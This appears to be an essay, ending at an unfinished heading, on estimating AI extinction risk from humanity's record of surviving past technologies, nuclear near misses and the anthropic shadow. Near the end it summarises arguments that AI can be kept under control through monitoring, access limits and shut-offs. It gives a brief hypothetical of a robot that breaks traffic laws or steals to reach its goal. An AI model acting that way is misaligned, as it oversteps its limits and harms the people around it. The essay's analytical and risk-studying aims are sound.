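CFCs belong on a list of every technology, even though they were later banned, because people made and used them for decades. The "successfully banned or restricted" weapons that Elmore mentions belong on it for the same reason. Armies have used both nuclear and chemical weapons, and humanity has lived with the danger.

Inventions that were never built are a different case. According to Albert Speer, whom Bostrom cites, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the possibility of a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, which may have further reduced Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb. Germany never built one. Whatever the reason for that restraint, we can learn something from it about how people respond to frightening ideas, but not how dangerous a German bomb would have been.

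Counting inventions that people abandoned before building them can lower the estimated risk. Suppose humanity has built and survived ten threatening inventions and abandoned five others at the planning stage. The rule of succession gives a risk of 8.3% if only the ten count and 5.9% if all fifteen do. The lower figure applies to a dangerous invention that somebody has only thought of, since people may still decide against building it. For an invention that people are going to build, 8.3% is the better estimate. Even that may be too low, because if people tend to abandon the most dangerous ideas, the inventions they do build are safer than a random selection would be.

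A ban doesn't show that nobody built the banned technology. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* discusses laser enrichment, a cheaper way to prepare uranium for power stations or bombs. It argues that companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey a ban, while North Korea and Iran might not. Anyone who leaves a technology out of the count because governments prohibited it should first check whether somebody built it anyway.

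## How finely the record is divided

Even if nuclear weapons belong in the count, they could be one entry or several. Bostrom counts them as one gray ball. A timeline of inventions may give separate entries to nuclear fission (1938), plutonium (1940), the reactor (1942), the atomic bomb (1945) and the hydrogen bomb (1952), with another for the V-2 rocket (1942), an ancestor of the missiles that now carry the bombs. Bostrom's count adds one safe case to the survival record, while the timeline adds six for the same history.

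### One timeline counted three ways

The 2023 estimates by Freitas-Groff run from about 0.6% to 6% because he counted past threatening inventions in three ways:

- He sorted the inventions he had picked from his timeline into fairly distinct categories and counted those. Inventions shared a category if a later one had made an earlier one obsolete.
- He counted the inventions one by one.
- He estimated the number of past cases from the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly claim could cause extinction.

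He then put each count through the Jeffreys formula and the 1% upper bound. These are his results for the chance of extinction within fifty years of a threatening invention:

| How he counted | Implied number of cases | Jeffreys estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category | 9 | 5.0% | 40.1% |
| By single invention | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| By share of emerging technologies | 7 | 6.3% | 48.7% |

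Freitas-Groff's write-up gives the percentages without the numbers of cases, so the numbers in the second column are reconstructed by working backwards from his formulas. For example, a Jeffreys estimate of 5% means that 1/(2n+2) = 0.05, so n = 9. This agrees with the upper bound he reports, since 1 − 0.01^(1/9) is 40.1%. The last count is about 6.9 before rounding, a fraction that could have arisen if he multiplied a share by a total.

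His ten-year estimates are slightly lower, at 4.5%, 0.5% and 5.9%, and imply about 10, 91 and 7.5 cases. Presumably an invention has to be fifty years old before it can pass a fifty-year test, so fewer inventions qualify. If so, his ten-year risk is lower only because the list is longer. The formula does not account for the shorter time in which something could go wrong.

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of how finely the record is divided. They cover the same inventions, but the estimate falls by a factor of eight when he counts each one separately. The gap between 81 and 7 has a different cause. Asking whether one person can imagine a path to extinction is a much looser test than asking whether people plausibly make such a claim.

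Freitas-Groff calls his choices subjective and warns that the estimates depend heavily on the prior. He suggests treating the Jeffreys figures as something like an upper limit, since they leave out everything else people know, including that humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years. These are good reasons to expect a lower number, but they don't help anyone choose between 5% and 0.6%.

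### Dividing the future as finely as the past

The 5% is the risk from one more category of technology, and the 0.6% is the risk from one more invention. If someone reads both figures as the risk from advanced AI, part of the drop from 5% to 0.6% comes from this difference in units. The 81 inventions are divided into nine categories, so the average category contains nine. If advanced AI is as big a development as a typical past category, it will also consist of about nine inventions, and an estimate based on the longer list has to include the risk from all nine.

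The formula for several future cases, m/(n+m+1), shows the size of the error under the uniform prior. The last column gives the same calculation under the Jeffreys prior.

| Past cases | Future cases | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| 81 | 9 | 9.9% | 5.1% |
| 81 | 1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Dividing the past more finely barely changes the answer if the future is divided just as finely. The low figures in the bottom row appear only when the past is divided finely and the future isn't divided at all. The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows whether advanced AI amounts to nine inventions.

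The bottom row is the right calculation for a single new invention of the same size as the 81, such as one new AI model. Someone who regards all of advanced AI as one more entry under computing can also defend 1.2%, but they need an argument for that view other than the length of the list. Someone who thinks advanced AI is as big as three past categories combined would get 25% from the same record, by counting 27 future inventions after 81 safe ones.

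### Estimates that do not depend on the unit

Even with the grain matched, the estimates under the uniform prior differ slightly, at 9.1% and 9.9%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains such gaps using two imaginary seismologists, Ada and Byron, whose region has gone a decade without an earthquake. Ada counts one quiet decade, so the rule of succession gives her a 1 in 3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Byron counts ten quiet years, so the same rule gives him a 10 in 21 chance, or 48%, over the same period.

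Ada and Byron have the same record and the same question, but they started with different beliefs. Before looking at the record, Ada put the chance of an earthquake in any given decade at 50%. Byron put it at 50% for a single year, which works out at 91% for a decade. Similarly, applying the uniform prior to categories gives the first category a 50% chance of causing extinction, while applying it to single inventions gives the first nine inventions together a 90% chance. Counting single inventions therefore starts from a higher estimate of the risk. With only one past category, the two methods would give 33% and 47% for the next category. After nine, they give nearly the same estimate.

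To remove the gap, Sevilla and Erdil stop counting trials and assume that disasters arrive at some unknown average rate. They look for a prior on that rate that stays the same whether people measure time in days or decades, and find that it must be inversely proportional to the rate. For a record with no disasters, this prior gives a future risk of zero, which they call absurd. So they return to the rule of succession and take its limit as they divide the record into ever smaller pieces. After a stretch of length T without a disaster, the chance of at least one in a further stretch of length t approaches t/(T+t). That gives 10% both for nine past categories and one future one, and for 81 past inventions and nine future ones.

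Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule has most of the faults of Laplace's. Using it is still equivalent to assuming that one disaster has already happened, so it is a poor guide when there is good reason to think the event is a long way off.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes instead choosing the starting probability from evidence or common sense and scaling it to the unit. The rule becomes 1/(N+M+2), where N is the number of cases without the event and M reflects how unlikely the event seemed at first. For nuclear war, someone counting in years might set M at 50, which gives a risk of about 1 in 50 in the first year. The same person counting in months would start with a risk of about 1 in 600 in the first month.

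The same fix works for inventions. Suppose someone sets M at 50 for a category and at 450 for a single invention, because each category holds nine inventions. After the clean record, the estimated risk from one more category is 1.6% when counting by category and 1.7% when counting by invention. In this example, the nine safe categories lowered the estimate only slightly, from 1.9%.

Both repairs still require a judgement about how big advanced AI is. The formula t/(T+t) works well for earthquakes because everyone agrees that the next decade is as long as the last one, but technology has no agreed unit like the year. Someone who applies the formula to inventions no longer needs to count the old ones, but still has to say how large the new one is compared with all of them together.

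### Related inventions are not independent evidence

The formulas also treat each entry as an independent test, but entries that share causes and safeguards are not independent. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb as its trigger, and a long-range missile could threaten humanity mainly because of the warhead it carries. The same governments control all three weapons, and fear of retaliation discourages their use. Humanity survived all three because deterrence held, and if it had failed, all three would probably have been used in the same war.

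The three inventions provide partly overlapping evidence, so together they count as more than one independent case but less than three. For example, nobody had seen a large fusion explosion before the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, so that test settled some questions the atomic bomb had left open.

Survey researchers have a similar problem. If they question nine pupils at each of nine schools, the 81 answers carry less information than answers from 81 pupils at different schools, because pupils at one school tend to resemble each other. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

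effective sample size = n / (1 + (c − 1)r)

Here n is the number of items and c is the number in each cluster. The correlation r measures how alike the items within a cluster are: r is 0 if they are no more alike than items from different clusters, and 1 if they always have the same outcome.

For 81 inventions in nine clusters of nine, a correlation of 0.5 makes the denominator 1 + 8 × 0.5, or 5. The 81 inventions are then worth about 16 independent cases, and the Jeffreys estimate is close to 3%. Other values of r give:

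| Correlation within a cluster (r) | Effective number of cases | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 45 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 2.9% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 9 | 5.0% |

Freitas-Groff's two estimates, 0.6% and 5%, are the two ends of this table. Counting single inventions amounts to assuming that surviving one invention is no evidence about others in its category, and counting categories amounts to assuming that all inventions in a category have the same outcome. Both assumptions are extreme, so a figure in between is a more reasonable estimate of the risk from one further invention.

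The formula also limits how much evidence a longer list can add. With nine clusters and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of cases can never exceed 18, however many items each cluster contains. Nine items per cluster already give about 16. Adding every warhead design and missile model would lengthen the list by thousands of entries but add less than two cases' worth of evidence.

Real clusters also differ in size. Suppose 73 of the 81 inventions belonged to one cluster and the other eight stood alone. With the same correlation, the big cluster would count as about two independent cases, for a total of about ten. A timeline with dozens of entries for military technology and only a few for biology could easily be this uneven.

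Statisticians devised the effective sample size to judge the precision of survey averages, so using it in the Jeffreys formula is a shortcut. A more serious difficulty is that nobody can measure r from the survival record. Survey researchers estimate r by checking whether answers vary less within schools than between them, but every entry in this record has the same outcome, so there is no variation to compare. The value has to come from a judgement about how much the inventions have in common.

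The correction also applies to future inventions. If advanced AI is a cluster of nine related inventions, those nine count as 1.8 independent cases when r is 0.5. The Jeffreys risk from 1.8 further cases after 16.2 safe ones is 5.1%, almost the same as the simple count of categories gave. The 3% figure is the risk from one more invention, so quoting it as the risk from all of advanced AI repeats the bookkeeping error in a milder form.

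### Looking for a natural unit of technology

Counting technologies would be easier if they came in natural units, as individual animals do. Economists and researchers who study culture have looked for such units for other purposes, and patents are the most obvious place to start.

In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. They wanted countable units because, without them, the idea that inventors combine technologies is more a metaphor than a model. The economist Paul Romer describes technologies as ideas about how to rearrange matter, energy and information, and W. Brian Arthur, another economist, describes them as means to fulfil a human purpose. Both definitions fit a bolt as well as an aircraft, so neither provides a unit to count.

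Youn and colleagues turned to patent law, which limits each patent to one invention made of a few closely related parts. They explain that under this rule an inventor can patent the many components of a jet engine, but not the engine itself. This unit works for lawyers but is odd for the survival record, because people who worry about a technology usually worry about the whole machine and what others will do with it.

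The Patent Office also sorts patents by the technologies that make them new. At the time of the study, it had 474 broad classes and about 161,000 detailed codes, one of which covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses an intermediate level of detail, dividing the US patent system into 1,757 domains. Each domain is a group of inventions that perform the same function using the same scientific knowledge. Together, the domains cover 97% of all patents.

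The rule of succession puts the risk from the next item at 1 in 476 for classes, 1 in 1,759 for domains and 1 in about 161,000 for codes, although these three divisions cover roughly the same body of invention. Examiners need detailed codes to check whether an invention is new, and the domains help researchers estimate how fast technologies improve, but neither purpose has anything to do with how technologies might kill people. Patents are an especially poor guide to the most important entries, because US law has barred patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons since 1946.

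The choice of unit also affects how much of the record falls in each period. Youn and colleagues found that patents and codes grew together until about 1870, after which new codes became much rarer. By the late nineteenth century there were some 150,000 codes, more than nine-tenths of the later total. But new combinations of codes kept appearing at a steady rate, about six for every ten patents. Someone counting codes would therefore conclude that humanity had survived most of its technologies before anyone split the atom, while someone counting combinations would place far more of the record in the twentieth century, when inventions had become more powerful.

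When examiners create a new code, the patent office reclassifies earlier patents that used the same capability. The count of nineteenth-century technologies therefore depends partly on distinctions that examiners drew later.

Arthur's account helps explain why a natural unit is hard to find. He sees technologies as combinations of earlier technologies, whose parts are technologies too. A missile contains a guidance system, which contains circuits, which contain transistors. A list of technologies could sensibly stop at any of these levels. The patent data fit this account, since 77% of the patents in the study combine at least two codes.

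A long list of safe parts is also weak evidence that untried combinations of them are safe. Rockets and nuclear explosives, for example, are much more dangerous together than apart. The 161,000 codes could form about 13 billion pairs, and inventors have tried only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Many of the rest would be useless, such as the espresso-making toothbrushes that Youn and colleagues mention.

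Another approach is to map how inventions descend from one another. Asterisk's *The universal tech tree* describes Étienne Fortier-Dubois's project to put all major innovations on one timeline with the connections between them, such as the one between the revolver and the movie camera. A map like this could help someone decide which inventions belong in the same cluster, but it can't be used to count inventions, because its maker has to choose what counts as a major innovation before drawing any connections.

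If inventions branched like species, each new branch might mark a new technology. *Promiscuous Inventions* (2019) reports that researchers have fitted family trees to languages, textiles and projectile points, and that tests suggest the trees fit cultural data about as well as they fit biological data. If lineages also blend and rejoin, there may be no clear boundary between one technology and the next. Even a perfect tree would not determine how finely to divide technologies, because biologists can count species, genera or families on the same tree and get a different number each time.

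The purpose of the survival record suggests a natural way to divide it, though none of these schemes does. The record is supposed to show how many separate chances humanity has had to destroy itself, so it makes sense to count dangers instead of devices. Two dangers would count separately to the extent that knowing one was safe would leave doubt about whether the other was. The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the missile would then share one entry for nuclear war, and the atomic bomb would have a second entry for the fear that it might ignite the atmosphere.

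Freitas-Groff's categories are close to this, but his test of obsolescence divides technologies differently. Missiles did not make warheads obsolete, so on a strict reading the two belong in separate categories, even though they would do their worst damage in the same war.

Counting distinct dangers requires understanding how each technology could kill everyone, and people often turn to the record because they lack that understanding of AI. Some of the dangers counted would also be largely past while others remain, which a list of inventions doesn't show. For example, the first nuclear test in 1945 largely put to rest the fear of igniting the atmosphere, but a nuclear war could still happen.

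## What counts as having survived a technology

Even a count of distinct dangers needs a rule for how bad an outcome must be to count as a failure, whose survival matters, and how long a technology must exist before anyone can judge how it turned out.

### How bad a failure has to be

If only human extinction counts as a failure, humanity has survived every past technology. Bostrom chose a lower threshold because he was asking when a danger would justify drastic measures such as constant surveillance, and a disaster well short of extinction could justify them. But his threshold is still very high. It requires 15% of people to die or world output to be more than halved for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world output fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression.

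The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses much lower thresholds in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. Seventeen events met his stricter definition of killing at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade.

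| Threshold | Deaths at today's population | Frequency since 1500, counted or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% dead | 8 million | 51 events, about one a decade |
| 1% dead within a decade | 80 million | 11 events, about two a century |
| 10% dead within a decade | 800 million | about one in 500 years |
| 15% dead | 1.2 billion | about one in 750 years |
| Extinction | everyone | none |

The first two rows are counts. The third is Steinhardt's estimate, based on his finding that, above 1%, an event ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare. The fourth is an estimate from the same pattern, using Bostrom's death toll. All four figures are rough because the older records are incomplete. The recorded rate of catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made less common.

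Extending the pattern in past disasters to extinction would be a mistake, because it implies an event that kills everyone about once every 5,000 years, or about forty times in the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. By contrast, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* describes fitting 111 types of statistical distribution to past war deaths, which gave astronomically low yearly chances of a war that ends humanity. The estimate for extinction depends almost entirely on the choice of curve, because the historical data cover only disasters that left most people alive.

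### Whether technology caused any of them

Steinhardt writes that people have developed many technologies and that none has caused a catastrophe in his sense. He takes this as a reason to worry less about AI, although he still expects AI to add ten percentage points to the 5% chance that some event kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years.

The claim depends on how he assigns causes. He found that technological disasters, such as industrial accidents, killed far fewer people than his five other kinds of event, but he counts people killed by artillery or bombing as war deaths. The Second World War killed about 60 million people, well over 1% of humanity, and armies with bronze swords could not have killed that many in six years. Later in the essay he makes the weaker claim that technology doesn't seem to be a "direct culprit" in most human catastrophes, which is easier to defend.

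His sources also tend to list events with a date and a name. Cigarettes killed roughly 100 million people during the twentieth century, far more than 0.1% of humanity, but no list of wars, famines or epidemics includes them. Someone who counts slow harms would have to record the mass-produced cigarette as a failure.

When the list of technologies is short, counting even one failure changes the estimate a lot. Under the rule of succession, each disaster adds one to the numerator, so ten technologies with one disaster give 2/12, or 16.7%, compared with 8.3% for ten with none. This is the chance that the next technology causes a catastrophe of the chosen size. If the threshold was set below extinction to include more failures, the result is not an estimate of extinction risk.

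### Who has to survive

Ocean-going ships count as a safe technology in a survival record for humanity as a whole, even if they were a black ball for the peoples of the Americas and Australia. Bostrom does not count them as a black ball for humanity because the people who suffered most did not invent them. The technology that helped *Homo sapiens* displace the Neanderthals likewise counts as a success in a record kept by *Homo sapiens*.

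Suppose ships reached ten isolated societies and six of them collapsed. Counting by society gives six failures in ten cases, while counting by species gives one success. Both counts are correct, but the species is the proper unit for estimating the risk of extinction. People who want to know whether their own society will survive a technology that others control would learn more from counting societies.

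Whether the colonized peoples survived still depends on the threshold, since many have living descendants and what ended was often a civilization or a way of life. Steinhardt notes that disease killed more people than war did in the European colonization of the Americas. Ships carried the disease, but it is unclear whether those deaths count as a failure of seafaring, just as it is unclear whether artillery deaths count as a failure of artillery.

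### Nuclear near misses

Nuclear weapons are probably the hardest entry to score. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), states have used them in only one conflict in eighty years, and only a handful of crises since then have made their use even remotely plausible. But that record doesn't rule out that states came very close to using them again.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the best-known example. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras describes how American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Soviet procedure required three senior officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface and wait for orders from Moscow. The incident became public only in 2002, so for forty years people judged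 how close the crisis had come to war without knowing about perhaps its most dangerous moment.

President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reportedly put it at one in a hundred. They had much the same information, and Brookings' *How Not to Estimate the Likelihood of Nuclear War* argues that there is no way to decide between subjective estimates like these.

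Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, tried to do better by modelling three routes to nuclear war. For each, he estimated the chance of a trigger, took into account that no nuclear war had happened, and then judged how likely the trigger was to lead to war.

- **A crisis that gets out of hand.** He averaged Kennedy's and Bundy's figures to get 21.3% for the missile crisis. The safe outcome lowered this to 11.5%, and the safe outcomes of the other Cold War crises, which he treated as one more crisis of the same size, lowered it to 7.5%. Two crises at that risk give about 14%.
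- **A false alarm or accident.** He put this at 34.9% for the alarms that actually occurred. One night in 1983 had more influence on the figure than anything else. A Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence. Without that incident the estimate falls to 14.6%.
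- **A conventional war that turns nuclear.** He put this at 19.2%, based partly on how often the great powers fought general wars before 1945.

Lundgren puts the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War at 60.9% if one also allows for crises, alarms and wars that could have happened but didn't, and at 44.3% if one counts only the crises and alarms that did happen. Bostrom cites him as putting the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would avoid nuclear war below 50%. That matches the higher estimate, which implies a 39% chance of avoiding war, but not the lower one, which implies 56%. Both estimates depend heavily on judgement. When Lundgren halved or doubled all his inputs, the higher one ranged from 16.4% to 94.7%.

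Mueller and another political scientist, Kenneth Waltz, hold that the probability of nuclear war has always been very low. Waltz attributed this to deterrence, since leaders who know how destructive a nuclear war would be have strong reason not to start one. On this view, the near misses were less dangerous than they look, because somebody always had the motive and the opportunity to stop.

The long list of false alarms gives each side some support. The radiologist Alan Phillips, whose list Lundgren used, guessed that there had been about forty mishaps, each with a 1% or even a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war. At 10% each, all forty would pass safely only 1.5% of the time, so their safe outcomes are strong evidence against that figure. At 1% each, the chance of war would have been about one in three, and at one in 10,000 it would have been almost zero. Forty safe outcomes are plausible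 at either of these lower risks, so the record can't show whether the risk per mishap was 1% or far lower.

Experts still disagree enormously about nuclear risk. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent track records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's figures.

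### A nuclear war is not an extinction

Even if Kennedy was right, he was estimating the chance of a war, and many people could survive a nuclear war. Lundgren considers death tolls of 300 million, three billion, and 80% of the Cold War's average population of 3.9 billion. Even the 80% toll would have left almost 800 million survivors. A toll of 300 million is about 8% of that average population, which is below Bostrom's 15% threshold, although the damage might have crossed his economic threshold.

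In a short record, one technology survived at even odds can still raise the average risk considerably. Suppose there have been nine threatening technologies, as in Freitas-Groff's count by category. If eight carried no risk and nuclear weapons carried a 50% risk, the average risk was 0.5/9, or 5.6%. That is close to the 5.0% that the Jeffreys formula gives for nine survivals in nine cases, but here nuclear weapons account for all of the risk.

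Another way to use the near misses is to score the nuclear case as half a disaster, on the assumption that disaster would occur in half the reruns of history. The Jeffreys estimate then doubles, from 0.5/10 to 1/10. This shortcut works only if somebody already knows the odds in the nuclear case.

| Assumed chance of failure in the nuclear case | Average risk over nine cases | Jeffreys estimate with a partial score |
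|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy, for the missile crisis alone) | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| 60.9% (Lundgren's higher total) | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| 0.5% (even odds of war, and a 1 in 100 chance that the war kills everyone) | 0.06% | 5.05% |

Nuclear war itself counts as a failure in the first three rows, but only extinction does in the last. The 1 in 100 figure is invented, but any small number has a similar effect. Near misses with nuclear war therefore raise the estimated risk of a catastrophe far more than they raise the estimated risk of extinction.

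### Unfinished trials

Humanity has survived nuclear weapons for some eighty years, but they still exist, so nobody knows the final result. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Similarly, when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical study, the doctors know that the patient has lived at least that long, but not how much longer the patient will live.

Scouras points out that if the yearly risk of nuclear use stays constant, however small it is, the chance of use eventually approaches certainty. Hellman, who applies engineers' methods of risk analysis to deterrence, would accept a failure rate of 1 in 100 million a year, comparable to the risk of an asteroid that causes extinction. He contrasts this with a rate of 1% a year, which would give a 55% chance of failure within eighty years. With the remaining 45% chance, humanity could easily have come through its first eighty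 years with nuclear weapons at that rate, and the next eighty would be just as dangerous.

The risk from a technology can change over time. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when people gain a destructive capability and closing when they find an affordable defence or lose the capability. Nobody has found a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, so that vulnerability is still open. The danger can also grow long after a technology is introduced. Bostrom notes that advances in remote sensing, drones and AI now threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

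One remedy is to fix a period in advance, as Freitas-Groff did with fifty years. Nuclear weapons reached that mark in the 1990s. A fixed period makes the cases comparable, but it shows only whether humanity survived that long, not whether the technology will ever destroy it. It also excludes the youngest inventions, such as modern gene editing, which may resemble advanced AI more closely than older ones do.

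Counting young inventions as full successes would understate the risk. Suppose nine technologies have each been around for fifty years, and every technology carries the same unknown risk per year. Together they provide 450 technology-years of safe experience. The formula t/(T+t), which Sevilla and Erdil derived for records measured in time, then gives a 10% risk for the first fifty years of a tenth technology (T = 450, t = 50). If the nine are only ten years old, the number of survivors is the same, but they provide only 90 technology-years, and the estimate rises to 36%.

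### The anthropic shadow

Extinction differs from every other failure because nobody would be left to record it. An observation selection effect is a distortion that arises because only survivors are there to look at the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that such an effect makes people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that could destroy all observers occur. They wrote about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but the same reasoning would apply to dangerous inventions. With the probabilities from their main example, the argument runs as follows:

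1. Imagine 200 inhabited planets. In a given period, each has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and the inhabitants have only a 10% chance of surviving one.
2. On average, 100 planets have no eruption. Of the 100 that do, 90 lose all their inhabitants and 10 still have survivors.
3. That leaves 110 planets with somebody to check the record, and only 10 of them, or one in eleven, have an eruption to find.
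4. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high as the rate the survivors see.

If eruptions always killed everyone, no survivor anywhere would find one in the historical record, however common they were. Ćirković and colleagues think people should then put no confidence in estimates based on that record. On this view, we can learn nothing about the risk from the lack of extinctions in the record, because nobody could have seen anything else.

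Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, warned that Earth's long survival gives a false sense of security, so they looked for evidence that did not depend on that survival. If planet-destroying events in space were frequent, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, because life there would have had more time to evolve before disaster struck. Because Earth formed fairly late, they concluded that such events strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. Nobody has found similar evidence for the dangers of inventions.

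### Replies to the anthropic shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The four steps go from a known risk to what survivors will see. Someone estimating a risk has to reason in the other direction, and must also account for survival being more likely when the risk is low.

To see how the two effects combine, suppose the inhabitants of a planet have survived eleven periods and find one eruption in their record. They know that an eruption kills everyone 90% of the time and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in eleven.

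- Given that they survived, finding one eruption favours the higher chance by about 4 to 1. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
- Surviving eleven periods favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1, because frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone.
- Together, the evidence favours the lower chance by about 72 to 1.

Someone who ignored the danger to observers and compared one eruption in eleven periods with the two hypotheses would also get 72 to 1. The two effects cancel, so the ordinary estimate was right. Thomas calls the contrary view a form of base-rate neglect because it uses the first piece of evidence and leaves out the second.

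A defender of the anthropic shadow may reply that survivors can't treat their survival as evidence, because they could not have observed anything else. Thomas answers with two characters, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars. Jill would have lived to see a fatal eruption on Earth, so when she learns that Earth has gone a long time without one, she can conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth that Jill knows. He also knows that he is Jack, but it's hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

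*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay, makes a similar point with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You choose one at random, pull the trigger and live. If surviving gave you no evidence about which gun you had chosen, you would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But people who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who switch survive both about once in 1,000, because they have to use the dangerous gun in one of the two rounds.

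According to the essay, the anthropic shadow argument can be defended if we assume that there are a great many inhabited planets and that people must reason as if they were randomly chosen from only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. The second assumption has its own reference class problem, about observers instead of inventions. Nobody has a principled reason for choosing that class, or even a clear way to say what "the same point" means for an alien planet.

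Thomas's argument also relies on an assumption that some philosophers who work on such puzzles reject: that people should match their confidence to the known chances in ordinary situations, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. But rejecting this assumption doesn't automatically establish an anthropic shadow. There are two main views about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, they should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. According to *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, the effect doesn't arise under either view.

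*A Pin and a Balloon* still defends the shadow. It argues that survivors may live in a world where a natural catastrophe is long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. If that were right, a clean record would be a poor guide to how much disturbance the climate could take. But the replies are more persuasive, because a defender of the shadow still has to explain why Jack and Jill should draw different conclusions.

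### What remains for recent inventions

For most failures short of extinction, the anthropic shadow would hardly matter even if its defenders were right, because somebody would be left to record them. Suppose a nuclear war had an even chance of happening in some period and a 99% chance of leaving survivors. By the method of Ćirković and colleagues, the true rate of such wars would be only 0.5% higher than the rate survivors see, compared with 450% higher in their volcano example. Similarly, the collapse of societies after European ships arrived is in the record because other people lived to write about it.

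Near misses also remain useful evidence, because survivors can investigate them and learn how large the danger was, as historians did with Arkhipov's submarine. If a technology came close to killing everyone several times, humanity's survival should not reassure anyone, whichever theory of observers is right.

Any list compiled by survivors contains no human extinctions. If Thomas is right, that absence is ordinary evidence, and the formulas for a clean record need no special correction. But the record for recent inventions is much shorter than the record for natural hazards. In a calculation he discusses, humanity's 200,000 years of survival favour a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year over a risk of 7 in 100,000 a year by a factor of about a million. Eighty years of survival with nuclear weapons would favour the lower risk by less than 1%. Eighty years are strong evidence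 only against much higher risks, such as 2.8% a year, at which humanity would have had only a 10% chance of lasting this long.

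## Whether advanced AI belongs in the class

AI is a technology, but the forecast depends only on whether it shares the features that made earlier technologies survivable, and people disagree about that. Someone who has safely eaten hundreds of mushrooms from a grocer has learned little about a mushroom picked in the woods, because the grocer's selection kept them safe.

The history of nuclear weapons shows some of these protective features. Bombs need materials that are hard to make, and people such as Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov were in a position to stop a mistaken attack. With most other technologies, accidents were small enough to learn from, and slow adoption gave people time to learn. A difference between AI and earlier inventions affects humanity's chances of survival only if it weakens one of these safeguards or adds a new danger.

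### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs, though they expect it to transform the economy over several decades. They grant that AI differs from past technologies in obvious ways, but think it is similar enough that established patterns should hold unless there is specific evidence otherwise.

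One reason they expect control to succeed is that organizations hand over important decisions gradually. A system has to perform reliably on tasks where mistakes do little harm before anyone trusts it with more serious ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

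Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that unsafe competition between companies is an old problem. American steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners once cut corners because other people bore the consequences, and they stopped when regulation made them bear the consequences themselves. Engineers can also audit and monitor AI systems, restrict what they can access, and install automatic shut-offs.

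In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, but deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They argue that AI does good or harm when people put it to use, which leaves many opportunities to intervene after a new ability appears. Many of the limits on AI's power, they add, lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

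This is a stronger argument than the bare survival record because it explains why past technologies were survivable and why the explanation should still hold. But it is too narrow for a forecast about advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, and they don't try to predict what comes after the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but people still control it. They also expect AI not to become meaningfully more capable than people using AI, so someone who fears an AI that outthinks its users could accept most of their essay and still be afraid. They don't use the record to calculate a risk because they think AI risk has no useful reference class.

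### The case against

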